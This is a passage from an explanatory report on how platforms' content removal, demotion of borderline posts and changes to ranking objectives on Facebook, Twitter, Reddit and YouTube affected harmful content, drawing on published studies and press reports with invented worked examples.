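Facebook's removal of vaccine misinformation is a better test, because researchers have data from before and after. On 18 November 2020 Facebook took down one of its largest antivaccine pages. In December it announced that it would remove false claims about COVID-19 vaccines and accounts that repeatedly posted them, and in February 2021 it extended the policy to all vaccines. In *The efficacy of Facebook’s vaccine misinformation policies and architecture*, Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues (2023) followed 216 public pages and 100 public groups that mainly discussed vaccines. They projected the previous year's trends to February 2022, compared the projections with what happened, and compared antivaccine with provaccine pages and groups.

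Facebook removed 37 of the 114 antivaccine pages and 28 of the 92 antivaccine groups. Posts fell to 49% of the projected level in the pages and 32% in the groups, but engagement in the groups was 33% above its projection. The average post in a group therefore drew about four times as much engagement as the earlier trend implied (1.33 ÷ 0.32). Anyone at Facebook tracking only the number of posts would have thought the policy had succeeded.

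The evidence that engagement held up is weaker for pages than for groups. Engagement in pages was 27% below the projection, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 72% below to 90% above, so it could have been far below or far above the projection. In groups, the interval excludes a fall relative to trend. The increase relative to provaccine groups was not statistically significant, but there were only eight provaccine groups to compare them with. The first COVID-19 vaccines also became available within weeks of the policy, which probably raised interest in any claim about them. Comparing antivaccine with provaccine content corrects for that only if interest grew equally in both. A cautious reading is that total engagement with antivaccine content in public groups did not fall, though the policy may have kept it lower than it would otherwise have been.

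Several topics that appeared to break Facebook's rules also took up a larger share of posts on antivaccine pages. Among these, claims of severe reactions to COVID-19 vaccines grew most, with odds 41% above the trend. Broniatowski and colleagues suggest that page owners kept ahead of Facebook by promoting claims about the new vaccines that nobody had yet specifically debunked. A new false claim is an unlisted harm if the rule lists particular false claims, but a new version of a listed harm if the rule covers vaccine misinformation in general.

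Political polarisation, which the vaccine policy did not cover, is a better candidate for a different harm. The odds that a post linked to a politically polarised website rose by 35% in antivaccine pages and 51% in antivaccine groups. The increase in antivaccine pages was also larger than in provaccine pages. The odds that a post was about vaccine mandates in schools roughly doubled in antivaccine pages. But governments and schools were debating mandates during 2021, so people would have posted more about them under any policy. The data are consistent with displacement but don't distinguish it from a response to the news.

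### Removing the most visible accounts

Twitter announced in December 2020 that it would remove vaccine misinformation, and in March 2021 it added a "five strikes" policy that ended in suspension for repeat offenders. It enforced both until November 2022. In *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues (2025) used more than 400 million tweets to sort accounts into 25 communities by who retweeted whom. They then used earlier data to forecast each community's share of tweets about vaccines and compared the forecasts with the actual shares.

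The most prominent American vaccine sceptics, the most likely targets, tweeted less. The odds that a tweet came from them were 67% below the forecast after removals began and 22% below it under the strikes policy. Every other vaccine-sceptical community grew under the strikes policy, and the odds that a tweet came from a community of sceptical doctors were nearly five times the forecast. Sceptical communities' combined share of the sampled tweets rose from about 25% before the policies to about 60% by the end of 2022. A similar shift followed Twitter's removal of 70,000 accounts on 8 January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol. The community that included President Trump's account tweeted much less, while right-wing influencers and commentators later made up larger shares of the tweets than forecast.

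A platform that evaluates a ban by following only the targeted accounts will therefore miss the most important part of the response. The rise to 60% calls for some caution, because a community's share also grows when other people stop talking, and by late 2022 many users without strong views may have lost interest in vaccines. Broniatowski and colleagues avoid causal language for reasons like this, and argue only that such large and long-lasting rises are hard to reconcile with a policy that worked.

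Sceptics also tweeted more about civil liberties, morality and politics, which the misinformation policy didn't cover. The researchers tentatively suggest that people who felt their freedom was under threat pushed back. This would be a shift to unlisted content, but an argument against vaccine mandates isn't necessarily harmful, so calling the shift displacement would require evidence that it hurt somebody.

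### Moving to another site

Reddit can ban an entire community, called a subreddit. In November 2017 it banned r/Incels, a forum for men who believe their looks condemn them to rejection. In February 2020 it stopped most users from posting on r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump that critics had denounced as racist. Leaders of both communities organised moves to standalone websites. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) compared each community's last 120 days on Reddit with its first 120 days on the new site.

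When the communities moved, daily posts fell by an estimated 55% of their earlier average for the Trump community and 73% for the Incels. The numbers of active users and newcomers also fell. These figures measure the break from the earlier trend, and the totals over the whole period look different.

| Community | Users before | Users after | Posts before | Posts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump supporters | 80,002 | 38,510 | 2.95 million | 2.67 million |
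| Incels | 18,088 | 2,270 | 358,000 | 411,000 |

The number of people posting fell by half in one community and by seven-eighths in the other, but total posts fell by only 10% among the Trump supporters and rose by 15% among the Incels. Some of the change in posting had causes other than the bans. Posting on the Trump site rose sharply after the killing of George Floyd in May 2020, and the Incel community was already growing quickly before its ban. The Reddit totals are slightly too low because the data service had faults on a few days. Still, both bans reduced the number of participants far more than the number of posts.

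Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether the move had provoked the members who stayed. They matched users with the same username on both sites and found that these people had been unusually active on Reddit and posted less after the move. This is evidence against the idea that the ban energised a core group, but they could match only about 20% of the new Trump site's users and 13% of the new Incel site's.

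The content became more hostile in one of the two communities. Among posts that mentioned the Trump supporters' usual targets, such as Democrats and leftists, the share a classifier rated toxic rose from about 2.1% to 3.0%. Words for those targets also became rarer on the Trump site, so the total number of toxic posts about them may have risen or fallen. The toxic share did not change significantly among the Incels. The clearest benefit is that fewer people joined. *Quantifying How Hateful Communities Radicalize Online Users* (2022) finds that users' hate speech increased as soon as they became active in a hateful subreddit, although it had already been rising before they joined.

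When Parler went offline, its users replaced it more fully. Amazon stopped hosting the social network, which was popular with conspiracy theorists and the far right, on 11 January 2021, after the Capitol attack, and it returned on 25 February. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) used panels of Americans who had agreed to let the Nielsen Company track their devices. It compared Parler's users with similar people who used other fringe sites, such as Gab and Rumble.

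The chance that a Parler user visited Parler on a given day fell by 7.4 percentage points on computers and 17.6 on phones. The chance that they visited another fringe site rose by 10.9 points on computers and 15.9 on phones. Their total use of fringe sites didn't change significantly, so the harm, as far as visits measure it, did not fall. The sample was only 996 people in a period of unusual political unrest, and the study could have missed a modest change. Unlike the Reddit comparison, though, it includes people who only read, and it covers eleven fringe platforms instead of one successor site.

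*Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026), a study of Voat, a rival to Reddit, shows that talk of migrating to Voat and activity there can diverge after Reddit intervenes. Even good data from a destination platform can therefore mislead researchers who treat loud announcements of a mass departure as strong evidence of one.

### Bans after which the harm or the attention fell

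Several studies find that removing content reduces harm. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues summarise two studies of Reddit's 2015 bans, which closed five subreddits for harassment. Members who stayed on Reddit used much less hate speech afterwards, and their attempts to set up replacement subreddits failed. These results cover only Reddit, not what departing members did elsewhere.

In *Disrupting hate*, Thomas and Wahedi (2023) tested substitution directly on Facebook. Both worked at Meta, which gave them daily data on what users saw. On six occasions Facebook had removed several hundred core members of a hate organisation at once. Because the removals happened at different times, they could compare the audiences of organisations that had already lost their core members with the audiences of those that hadn't. They followed 26,359 people, who had seen an average of 4.9 hateful items a day. After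 a removal, that average fell by nearly half an item, or about a tenth. The decline remained when they left out posts by the removed members, so the audience did not make up the loss with hateful posts from other sources.

The average combined two different responses. People who had seen the most of the organisation's posts viewed and produced more hateful content at first, but within two months they too were engaging with less of it. People who had seen the least viewed less from the start. Thomas and Wahedi used Facebook's hate-speech classifier to identify hateful posts, with a dictionary of slurs and ideological phrases as a check. Their data can therefore rule out that similar hateful content replaced the removed posts on Facebook, but not a rise in some other harm or a move to another site.

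Removing a famous person from a platform seems to reduce interest in that person elsewhere too. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) analyses 165 removals affecting 101 influencers. Twelve months later, Google searches for them were 63% lower and views of their Wikipedia pages 43% lower than expected from the comparison group. Temporary suspensions also reduced attention. This is strong evidence against the common worry that a ban makes its target more famous. It doesn't show that the audience lost interest in the influencer's subject, because people who stop searching for one conspiracy theorist may have found another.

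Randomised evidence is rare. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, each with 100,000 users. The trials tested ways of making offensive content less visible, and found that filtering made users' behaviour neither better nor worse. Like other holdout tests, they can't show how producers would adapt to a filter that covered the whole platform.

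### What predicts each outcome

The cases differ in how much effort the audience needed to get around the removal.

| What the platform or host removed | Easiest alternative for the audience | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hashtags (Instagram) | Change a letter | The same harm continued under new tags; total unknown |
| Vaccine misinformation and repeat offenders (Twitter) | Follow a neighbouring account | Prominent sceptics tweeted less, others more |
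| Vaccine misinformation (Facebook) | Join a surviving group | Posts fell, engagement in groups did not |
| An entire fringe network (Parler) | Open another fringe site | No significant change in total fringe use |
| Whole communities (Reddit) | Register on a new site | Far fewer people, but not far fewer posts |
| Leaders of hate organisations (Facebook) | Find similar posts without the organisers' help | Views of hateful posts fell by about a tenth |

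The harm was more likely to fall when alternatives took more effort to find, but six cases with different topics and measurements can't establish a rule. Other evidence also suggests that the available alternatives matter. Reddit banned a subreddit devoted to mocking fat people in 2015, when the receiving site, Voat, was tiny. It closed its QAnon conspiracy communities in 2018, when Voat already had several of its own. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) argues that the state of the receiving site may matter as much as the people who arrive. Users' existing ties to the original site matter too. *Understanding Online Migration Decisions Following the Banning of Radical Communities* (2022) found that people with more varied interests on Reddit were less likely to abandon it completely, while more toxic and emotional users were more likely to migrate.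 A warning can also make leaving easier. Moderators of r/The_Donald used the months after Reddit restricted the subreddit's visibility to build and advertise a backup site.

Platform design also affects how hard it is to get around a ban. Broniatowski and colleagues argue that Twitter is especially hard to moderate because any account can share posts from any other, while Reddit's separate communities leave fewer routes around a ban. They place Facebook in between. Their results fit this theory, but they compare only a few platforms, and each removed different content.

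Audience demand affects how many people will make the effort to adapt. Broniatowski and colleagues' simulation of the Facebook policy matched the data best when it assumed that removals had moved demand to the remaining pages and groups instead of reducing it. "There's a broader ecosystem and there's demand for this content," Broniatowski said in IDDP's *How Covid misinformation stayed one step ahead of Facebook*. When demand is strong, the same harm is more likely to reappear under a new name or on another site, because people are looking for that specific material. The harm is more likely to fall if demand is weak, as it did among the less engaged users whom Thomas and Wahedi followed.

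When users have little demand for the removed content, the ranking model also has more influence over what replaces it. Someone who never searched for hateful posts won't search for replacements, but will see whatever the feed shows next, which could be harmful in a different way. None of these studies measured everything that replaced the removed posts.

The scope of a platform's rule determines which alternatives remain. A ban on a hashtag covers only one spelling, so the nearest unblocked strategy is the same post with another spelling. A ban on false claims about vaccines makes respelling less useful but leaves related subjects open, such as mandates. A ban on an organisation's core members applies whatever they write about, so they have to return under new accounts or go elsewhere.

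Broader rules remove more harmless material. While Facebook was removing vaccine misinformation, it also took down 12 of the 102 provaccine pages, and posts in provaccine pages fell to 72% of their earlier trend. Before choosing how broad to make a rule, designers can sample the posts it would remove and find the smallest change that would let each one through. If changing a single letter is enough, they should expect the same harm to return. If the post would need a new subject, they should measure that subject before the rule takes effect.

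## Demoting content: borderline posts and the size of the penalty

If a platform only removes forbidden posts, a producer who changes a post just enough to pass keeps its whole audience. Demotion lowers a post's ranking score without removing it, so a platform can penalise posts by degree. In a November 2018 note, *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement* (copy in emails from the Dutch Ministry of Health, 2020), Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for penalising borderline content this way. Borderline content comes close to breaking a platform's rules but does not break them.

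Zuckerberg wrote that the closer a post comes to the line, the more people engage with it on average, even when they tell Facebook afterwards that they don't like it. He said the pattern seemed to exist "no matter where we draw the lines" and in almost every category of content. His examples were photos of people in revealing clothing or sexually suggestive poses, and offensive posts that fall short of hate speech. The posts about bodies and dieting in Meta's later study of teenagers are borderline in the same sense.

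### Why moving the line isn't enough

Suppose that posts get the same number of views unless Facebook demotes them, and that more provocative posts draw more reactions. The figures here are invented.

| Type of post | Reactions with no penalty | With a 50% cut for nearly prohibited posts only | With a cut that grows towards the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 100 | 100 (no cut) |
| Lively | 120 | 120 | 90 (25% cut) |
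| Provocative | 150 | 150 | 75 (50% cut) |
| Nearly prohibited | 200 | 100 | 60 (70% cut) |

With no penalty, a producer who wants reactions will post nearly prohibited material. If Facebook bans that material too, the producer's best choice becomes provocative posts, which are now nearest the line. Zuckerberg objects that wherever Facebook draws the line, producers still have an incentive to post as close to it as possible. Moving the line could still do some good. If reactions depend only on how provocative a post is, a stricter line makes the most popular permitted posts milder. But if people enjoy whatever is nearly forbidden, posts next to the new line would gain reactions, which would cancel part of the benefit. Zuckerberg doesn't say in his note which of these Facebook found.

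A 50% cut applied only to nearly prohibited posts has the same weakness as a ban, because producers can switch to provocative posts and get 150 reactions. If the cut grows as posts get closer to the prohibited line, mild posts get the most reactions and producers gain nothing by approaching the line. This works only if distribution falls proportionally faster than engagement rises. Nearly prohibited posts get a third more reactions per view than provocative ones, so their distribution must be more than a quarter lower. A platform can't tell whether its penalty is large enough to reverse the incentive unless it has measured how steeply engagement rises.

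The penalty also applies only to what classifiers recognise. Facebook trained AI systems to detect borderline content, mainly clickbait and misinformation. A post that is provocative in a way no classifier measures keeps its 200 reactions, while every recognised type gets 100 or fewer. Before the penalty, it had no advantage over other nearly prohibited posts. A graded penalty can therefore remove the incentive to post content that nearly breaks a listed rule, while strengthening the incentive to find provocative content that the classifiers miss.

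### Evidence for the curve

Zuckerberg attributed the curve to "our research" but gave no sample, no measure of closeness to the line and no figure for how much engagement rose. His note included a graph of the natural pattern and another of the pattern after the penalty, both of which the technology site Packt Hub reproduced. To test the claim that the curve moves with the line, Facebook would have to move a line and compare engagement per view for posts at the same distance from it before and after the move. Total engagement wouldn't be enough, since a post may get more reactions simply because the ranking shows it to more people.

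Other internal research links high engagement and reach to low quality in general, but doesn't show that engagement peaks next to a prohibition. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 Facebook analysis in which posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to count as low quality on the company's own scoring system. In a 2020 analysis, surveyed users more often rated posts with very high reach, especially the top 1–2%, as "bad for the world". Many of the platform staff at their workshop had seen similar negative correlations, particularly for political and health content, though not everywhere.

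Even the weaker claim is hard to establish from the posts users see. If the ranking penalises low-quality posts, they will appear only when their predicted engagement is high enough to outweigh the penalty. Low-quality posts would then look more engaging than the other posts shown, even if quality and engagement were unrelated in the full pool. Cunningham and colleagues give a similar warning, although their workshop participants felt that the evidence for a negative relationship between quality and engagement was often sufficient.

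### How large a cut has to be

Suppose one post scores 900 and everything else available to a user scores 100. A 50% penalty cuts the post's score to 450, so it still ranks first. It falls below the others only if the penalty exceeds about 89%. In general, a post with score s falls below a competitor with score c only if the penalty is larger than 1 − c/s. For a post that scores 150, that threshold is one third, so a 50% penalty moves it to the bottom. The same penalty can therefore leave the most engaging posts at the top, and if Zuckerberg's curve is right, borderline posts are often among them.

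Facebook's employees described this problem in internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed in 2021. The average post scored a few hundred points, but scores could reach a billion or more, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a newsletter summary of the Washington Post's reporting. Nieman Lab (2021), summarising the same reporting, explains that Facebook could halve the score of a post it judged bad, but a post with an extremely high score would stay at the top of the feed. One employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working." Even a 90% cut would reduce a billion points only to 100 million, still hundreds of thousands of times the average.

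Bloomberg's *Facebook Hobbled Team Tasked With Stemming Harmful Content* describes an internal report of October 2019, which also found that even a 90% demotion made little difference to posts that engagement-boosting algorithms had amplified hundreds of times. A post amplified 300 times would still be amplified 30 times after the cut. The report's author worried that the feed was "becoming an arms race" between teams writing code with conflicting aims. The press accounts establish that some posts could keep their reach after a demotion, but they don't identify any of these posts or report how often this happened. Only a few posts had such extreme scores, though a few viral posts can account for many views.

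Designers can avoid the problem by capping the score before applying the penalty. With a cap of 300, the item that scored 900 would fall to 90 after a 70% cut, below the others. Designers could also move the item down a set number of places, whatever its score. In either case, they should check how many views the penalty removes, because the percentage cut from the score is a poor guide to the loss in views.

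A software failure gives a rough measure of how many views demotion removes. From October 2021 to March 2022, a bug stopped Facebook from properly demoting debunked misinformation, nudity and violence, and affected up to half of all News Feed views, according to Engadget's *Facebook News Feed bug injected misinformation into users' feeds for months*. Views of the misinformation rose by up to 30%. If demotion had failed completely for everyone, it would normally have removed about 23% of such views (0.3 ÷ 1.3). If it failed completely for half of the views, it normally removed about 38% (0.6 ÷ 1.6). Both figures use the highest reported increase. According to Gizmodo, Meta told The Verge, which broke the story, that the increases in its internal metrics were small and temporary. Fortune (2022) notes that the internal report left many questions open.

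### Why short tests make demotion look costly

Even a penalty of the right size may fail a launch test, because it can reduce user activity at first and increase it only later. For example, Facebook users in a holdout group whose ranking used fewer quality terms were more active than other users after a month but less active after two years. Removing the terms against clickbait and "ad farms", websites that exist mainly to show advertisements, mattered most. Cunningham and colleagues don't give the size of the later difference.

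YouTube saw the same reversal sooner, after it lowered the ranking of videos that a classifier labelled "trashy" or "tabloid-style". Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above the holdout group's.

A likely explanation is that people watch a trashy video as soon as they see it, while the feeling that the site wastes their time builds up over many visits. In an invented example, a demotion cuts watch time by 0.5% at once, then raises it by 0.05 percentage points a week as satisfied users come back more often. Watch time is still down 0.4% at the end of a typical two-week launch test, so a company that judged the demotion by watch time would reject it. But the effect reaches zero after ten weeks, and after twenty the company has made up all the lost watch time.

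The benefit is also harder to detect at any given moment. Clicks and views are plentiful, but a Facebook document described measures of users' sentiment as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". Company incentives add to the bias. Bloomberg reported that Haugen told the media consortium a data scientist might drop a proposal with long-term benefits because it couldn't show results within three or six months.

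Two experiments don't prove that every demotion eventually recovers the activity it loses at first. Platforms are more likely to keep and discuss the demotions that did, and the YouTube result comes from a member of its own staff, Cristos Goodrow. Higher activity also doesn't mean less harm.

### YouTube's borderline videos

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would demote borderline content more broadly by recommending fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules or could misinform people in harmful ways, such as by promoting fake miracle cures, a flat earth or false claims about the 9/11 attacks. The videos stayed on the site, and the change applied to less than 1% of its content.

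YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* reported that by June, US watch time of borderline content from recommendations had fallen by over 50%. In December, after more than 30 changes, YouTube (2019) reported an average drop of 70% between January and four weeks in September and October. That figure covers US watch time from recommendations of channels the viewer didn't subscribe to. It excludes watch time from subscriptions, searches and links from other sites, as well as any harmful video that YouTube hadn't classified as borderline.

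*A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos* (2020), an outside study of recommendations from informational channels, confirmed that YouTube recommended significantly fewer conspiracy videos, though the number later partly rebounded. The conspiracy videos also came from different channels. The ten channels with the most conspiracy recommendations before April 2019 fell from more than 20% of all conspiracy recommendations to less than 0.5%, while five others rose from less than 0.5% to 25%. Most of those five mixed conspiracy videos with legitimate ones.

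The five channels almost certainly got more recommendations despite the smaller total. Even if the total had fallen by 70%, as YouTube's watch-time figure might suggest, they would have gone from under 0.5 to 7.5 recommendations for every 100 made before the change, at least a fifteenfold increase. The researchers suggest that producers may have worked out how to get around the system, or that YouTube may have caused the rebound itself, by automating a process people had done by hand or by relaxing its criteria because engagement or satisfaction had dropped. They also suspect that YouTube had exempted the five channels from demotion.

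Effects on other sites were also mixed. *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (2020) found that people shared conspiracy videos less on Twitter and Reddit when there was evidence that YouTube had stopped recommending them. But sharing of a larger set of videos from conspiracy-oriented channels increased on Reddit. The researchers suggest that the policy may have pushed people towards less overtly harmful conspiracy content. This would fit the nearest unblocked strategy, but they didn't establish that the policy caused the increase.

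Later tests can't settle how well the 2019 change worked. *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (2022) compared YouTube's recommendations with those in an audit from mid-2019 and found no significant overall difference, although individual topics had changed. Since the earlier audit took place months after the January announcement, the comparison shows only whether recommendations improved further. An average across topics can also hide failures on particular ones. *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023) cites a repeat of the 2019 audit, apparently the 2022 study, as evidence that recommendations had worsened for topics such as 9/11 conspiracies, which YouTube had named as a target.

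### Clickbait, engagement bait and what publishers did next

Facebook began demoting clickbait before it adopted the broader borderline penalty. Nieman Lab (2017) describes a crackdown on clickbait, low-quality web pages and pages that loaded slowly on phones. By 2019 the company was also demoting engagement bait, meaning posts that ask for likes, comments or shares. Facebook said in *People, Publishers, the Community* (2019) that it might also check whether a website got a disproportionate share of its traffic from Facebook, a signal known as click-gap. A publisher can get past a clickbait classifier by rewriting a headline, but can close a wide click-gap only by finding readers outside Facebook.

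Employees proposed another signal that ignores wording: whether a post had spread beyond the original poster's friends and followers. They estimated that demoting such posts could significantly reduce misinformation. Haugen told reporters that Facebook didn't adopt the proposal because it would have reduced the amount of content on the platform. A company spokesman told Bloomberg that Facebook did demote such posts, but sparingly, because the method affects harmless posts as much as false ones.

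No published study tracks clickbait publishers before and after the penalties, so the evidence of how they responded is indirect. Cunningham and colleagues report that between 60% and 80% of the posts on the top-20 most-viewed lists Facebook released in 2021 and 2022 failed basic quality checks. Common reasons were anonymous accounts, copied content and spammy networks of pages. Publishers who had relied on misleading headlines may have switched to copying popular posts, but copying was already common in 2019. The lists show that low-quality publishers could still produce some of Facebook's most-viewed posts after years of demotions.

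Researchers have better data on accounts that Facebook demoted for misinformation. Under its policy, Facebook could reduce distribution after two false posts within 90 days. *Measuring the effect of Facebook’s downranking interventions against groups and websites* found that engagement per article fell by a median of 41% to 47% for repeat-offender websites. Engagement per post fell by 16% for groups whose administrators complained of a demotion, and by 31% for groups that the researchers identified from fact-checkers' ratings.

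The demoted groups hardly changed what they did. Their median number of posts fell from 14.4 to 11.9 a day, a difference that could be due to chance, and links to unreliable websites made up about 10% of their links before and after. Total engagement with repeat-offender groups showed no trend during 2021. Enforcement against groups began in February of that year, which left almost no earlier period for comparison, so the study can't show whether total engagement would have been higher without the policy.

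One reason for the lack of change may be that a group could cancel a strike by deleting the offending post, as Facebook's notification told administrators. By then the post might already have reached most of its audience. The researchers recommend that Facebook keep half a strike on record after a deletion and count false posts over longer periods.

Producers also need some idea of the size of the penalty if it is to change what they post. In 2021 Facebook published its categories of demoted content but not how strongly it demoted each one. Its head of integrity policy said this was "for adversarial reasons", according to Press Gazette. New America's *Facebook Releases Information on Algorithmic Content Ranking, but More Transparency Is Needed* points out that outsiders couldn't tell whether Facebook demoted engagement bait as much as misinformation. Secrecy makes the penalty harder to evade,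 but it also prevents honest publishers from knowing how much they would gain by avoiding borderline posts.

### Meta's retreat from demotion

Meta dropped the general penalty for borderline content in October 2023, more than a year before its policy changes of January 2025. The change log in Meta's *Content Distribution Guidelines* shows that the company removed the borderline guideline in favour of personalised ranking. According to Meta's *Types of Content We Demote*, Facebook now makes such content less visible "for those who prefer not to see it".

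That undoes much of Zuckerberg's original plan, since producers can still gain by posting near the line as long as enough people don't object. Much also depends on how Meta identifies people's preferences. If it relies on engagement, it will show borderline posts to people who react to them but dislike them afterwards, such as a teenager who lingers on posts that make her feel worse about her body. Zuckerberg's reason for the penalty was that people engage with posts they later say they dislike.

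In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end professional fact-checking in the United States, limit its automated filters to illegal and severe violations, and require more confidence before removing a post. He acknowledged that "we're going to catch less bad stuff" but said Meta would wrongly remove fewer posts, according to the transcript in Hendrix (2025), *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations*. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, added that the company was ending most demotions of posts that its systems only predicted might break the rules.

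Meta also told its ranking teams to stop penalising misinformation in the United States, according to Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading*. The company's analyses had found that its classifiers could reduce the reach of viral hoaxes by more than 90%. That reduction is far larger than the effect of the 2021–22 bug would suggest, but the two figures may cover different posts, and the bug may have disabled only some demotions.

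In July 2025 Meta removed fourteen more guidelines, including those on ad farms, click-gap, suspicious virality, repeat violators and unsafe reporting about suicide. For most of them, the log doesn't record whether the demotion itself ended. If those demotions ended, Meta has given up one of the two quality terms that mattered most in its holdout, as well as a signal that publishers couldn't evade by rewording a post.

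Meta hasn't published data on what these changes did to users' feeds. Because the misinformation change applied only to the United States, the company could compare American feeds with those elsewhere. If its demotions had been replacing misinformation with other harms, misinformation should have risen in the United States after the change and those other harms should have declined. Outsiders would find this comparison difficult because in August 2024 Meta shut down CrowdTangle, the tool researchers had used to measure the effect of demotion on groups.

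## Changing what the ranking maximises

Platforms have also changed the ranking's objective, which removal and demotion leave in place. If a new objective rewards harmful posts less in general, designers don't have to name each kind. But the new objective is still a proxy, and some harmful posts may score well on it.

### From clicks to watch time

Until 2012 YouTube ranked recommendations to increase views, which in practice meant clicks. A misleading thumbnail could get a click even if the viewer left within seconds. YouTube gives the example of a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights who opens one promising video after another and finds people in their bedrooms talking about the match. In March 2012 the company began to favour suggested videos that kept people watching, and later that year it extended the change to search. Views fell by 20% at once, but total viewing time rose. Cunningham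 and colleagues also cite a long-term increase in retention, meaning more people kept coming back.

YouTube told creators that its new objective favoured videos that lengthened a viewer's whole visit, including whatever they watched next. To use invented figures, a four-minute clip that people finish before leaving the site contributes 4 minutes, while a ten-minute video that they abandon halfway but follow with 20 minutes of other videos contributes 25. Some creators had already shortened their videos to raise the proportion that people watched, and others had lengthened theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube warned that neither tactic would necessarily work. Within months of the change, producers were looking for ways to exploit the new objective as they understood it.

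Watch time dealt with misleading thumbnails, but it counts a minute the viewer regrets as much as one they value. *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) reports that critics inside and outside the company said watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. That is plausible, but the article gives no figures from before and after the change.

### From watch time to satisfaction

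In 2016 YouTube changed its recommendations again, to "focus on satisfaction". It asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time as "valued watchtime" only if they give four or five. Most viewers never answer, so a model trained on the existing answers predicts everyone else's. YouTube keeps some answers out of the training data to check these predictions. Suppose viewers spend 100 minutes on one video and value 30% of that time, and spend 60 minutes on another and value 80%. The second video has more valued watchtime, 48 minutes against 30, despite its shorter total.

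This objective doesn't account for harm from videos that viewers enjoy. YouTube acknowledges that someone may be very satisfied with videos claiming that the earth is flat. Bergen and Shaw report that the five latest videos from Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy, had over 30 times more likes than dislikes. Becca Lewis, a researcher at Stanford University, told them that extremist content often pleases its audience, so a score built on viewers' feedback won't identify it. Feedback can also be misleading when people organise to dislike a video they want to suppress.

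YouTube found in surveys that borderline content satisfied very few viewers. However, a personalised ranking predicts the rating that each viewer would give, so it can recommend these videos to the few people who like them, despite a low average rating. YouTube therefore still needed guardrails after changing its objective, and it added a separate score for accuracy and potential harm. Human evaluators score a sample of videos, and a model extends the scores to the rest.

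YouTube's satisfaction surveys had not ended other complaints either. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, asked volunteers to report videos they regretted watching. Between July 2020 and May 2021 they reported 3,362, most often for misinformation, violence, hate speech or spam, and 71% of the reports concerned videos that YouTube had recommended. So after years of surveys, YouTube was still recommending videos that people regretted watching. The 71% doesn't show that recommended videos were worse than others, because the volunteers chose to take part and recommendations account for much of the viewing on YouTube.

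There is better evidence that ranking by predicted survey answers can reduce a harm the survey doesn't cover. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether it predicted users would call them "worth your time" in a survey. Cunningham and colleagues report that views of misinformation fell by 12%. Facebook later added a model that predicted which posts a user would dismiss or otherwise mark as unwanted, and the prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8–10%.

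These results depend on which question the survey asks. Staff at the same workshop said that people answer "Does this post make you angry?" quite differently from "Do you think this post would make people angry?" Former Facebook employees have also claimed that the company picked the question "Is this post good for the world?" because the answers correlated with its existing measures of misinformation. If so, the survey partly reproduces the company's list of harms, and its success against misinformation is weak evidence about its effect on harms that the company never measured.

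### Meaningful social interactions

In 2018, Facebook replaced its earlier aim of showing people relevant posts with an objective called meaningful social interactions. The new objective gave more weight to predicted exchanges between people, such as comments and shares.

The measured benefits were small. In a holdout test that year, the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%. Facebook also surveyed 100,000 people, comparing those who had the new ranking with a group held out from it for six months. Cunningham and colleagues report that the survey found no difference in general well-being, though an average can hide an effect on a minority.

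People also comment on and share posts that provoke them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2021 study of Facebook and Twitter in which people shared posts about their political opponents about twice as often as posts about their own side. Staff at several platforms had found that heavily shared posts tended to be of lower quality, especially after passing through a long chain of users. An objective meant to encourage conversation could therefore encourage quarrels, although none of these findings compares Facebook before and after 2018.

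A platform might respond by giving less weight to angry reactions, the angry-face icons users can choose instead of a like, but this may not be enough. In a study of Mexican front-page news on Facebook, a two-standard-deviation increase in angry reactions was associated with 21% more shares, the largest figure for any reaction studied. An infuriating article can therefore get much of its score from predicted shares even if angry reactions count for nothing.

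In 2021 Facebook went further and removed all the weight on predicted comments and shares for political posts. The following example uses invented weights of 1 for a like and 10 for a comment or share.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Chance of a share | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political argument | 10% | 3% | 1% | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Political explainer | 15% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.30 | 0.15 |
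| Health rumour | 10% | 2% | 1% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The explainer now ranks above the argument, as the designers intended, but the health rumour ranks first because the change doesn't apply to it. Changing the objective for one subject lowers the scores of all posts on that subject, so designers need to know which posts will replace them. Two other platforms at the workshop had modified their ranking for both political and health posts, which would avoid this particular substitution. Cunningham and colleagues give no results for Facebook's change, so the example shows only what could have happened.

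### Ranking by what users say they want

An audit of Twitter compared three ranking objectives on the same users. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, while the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about every tweet, including who it was hostile to, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

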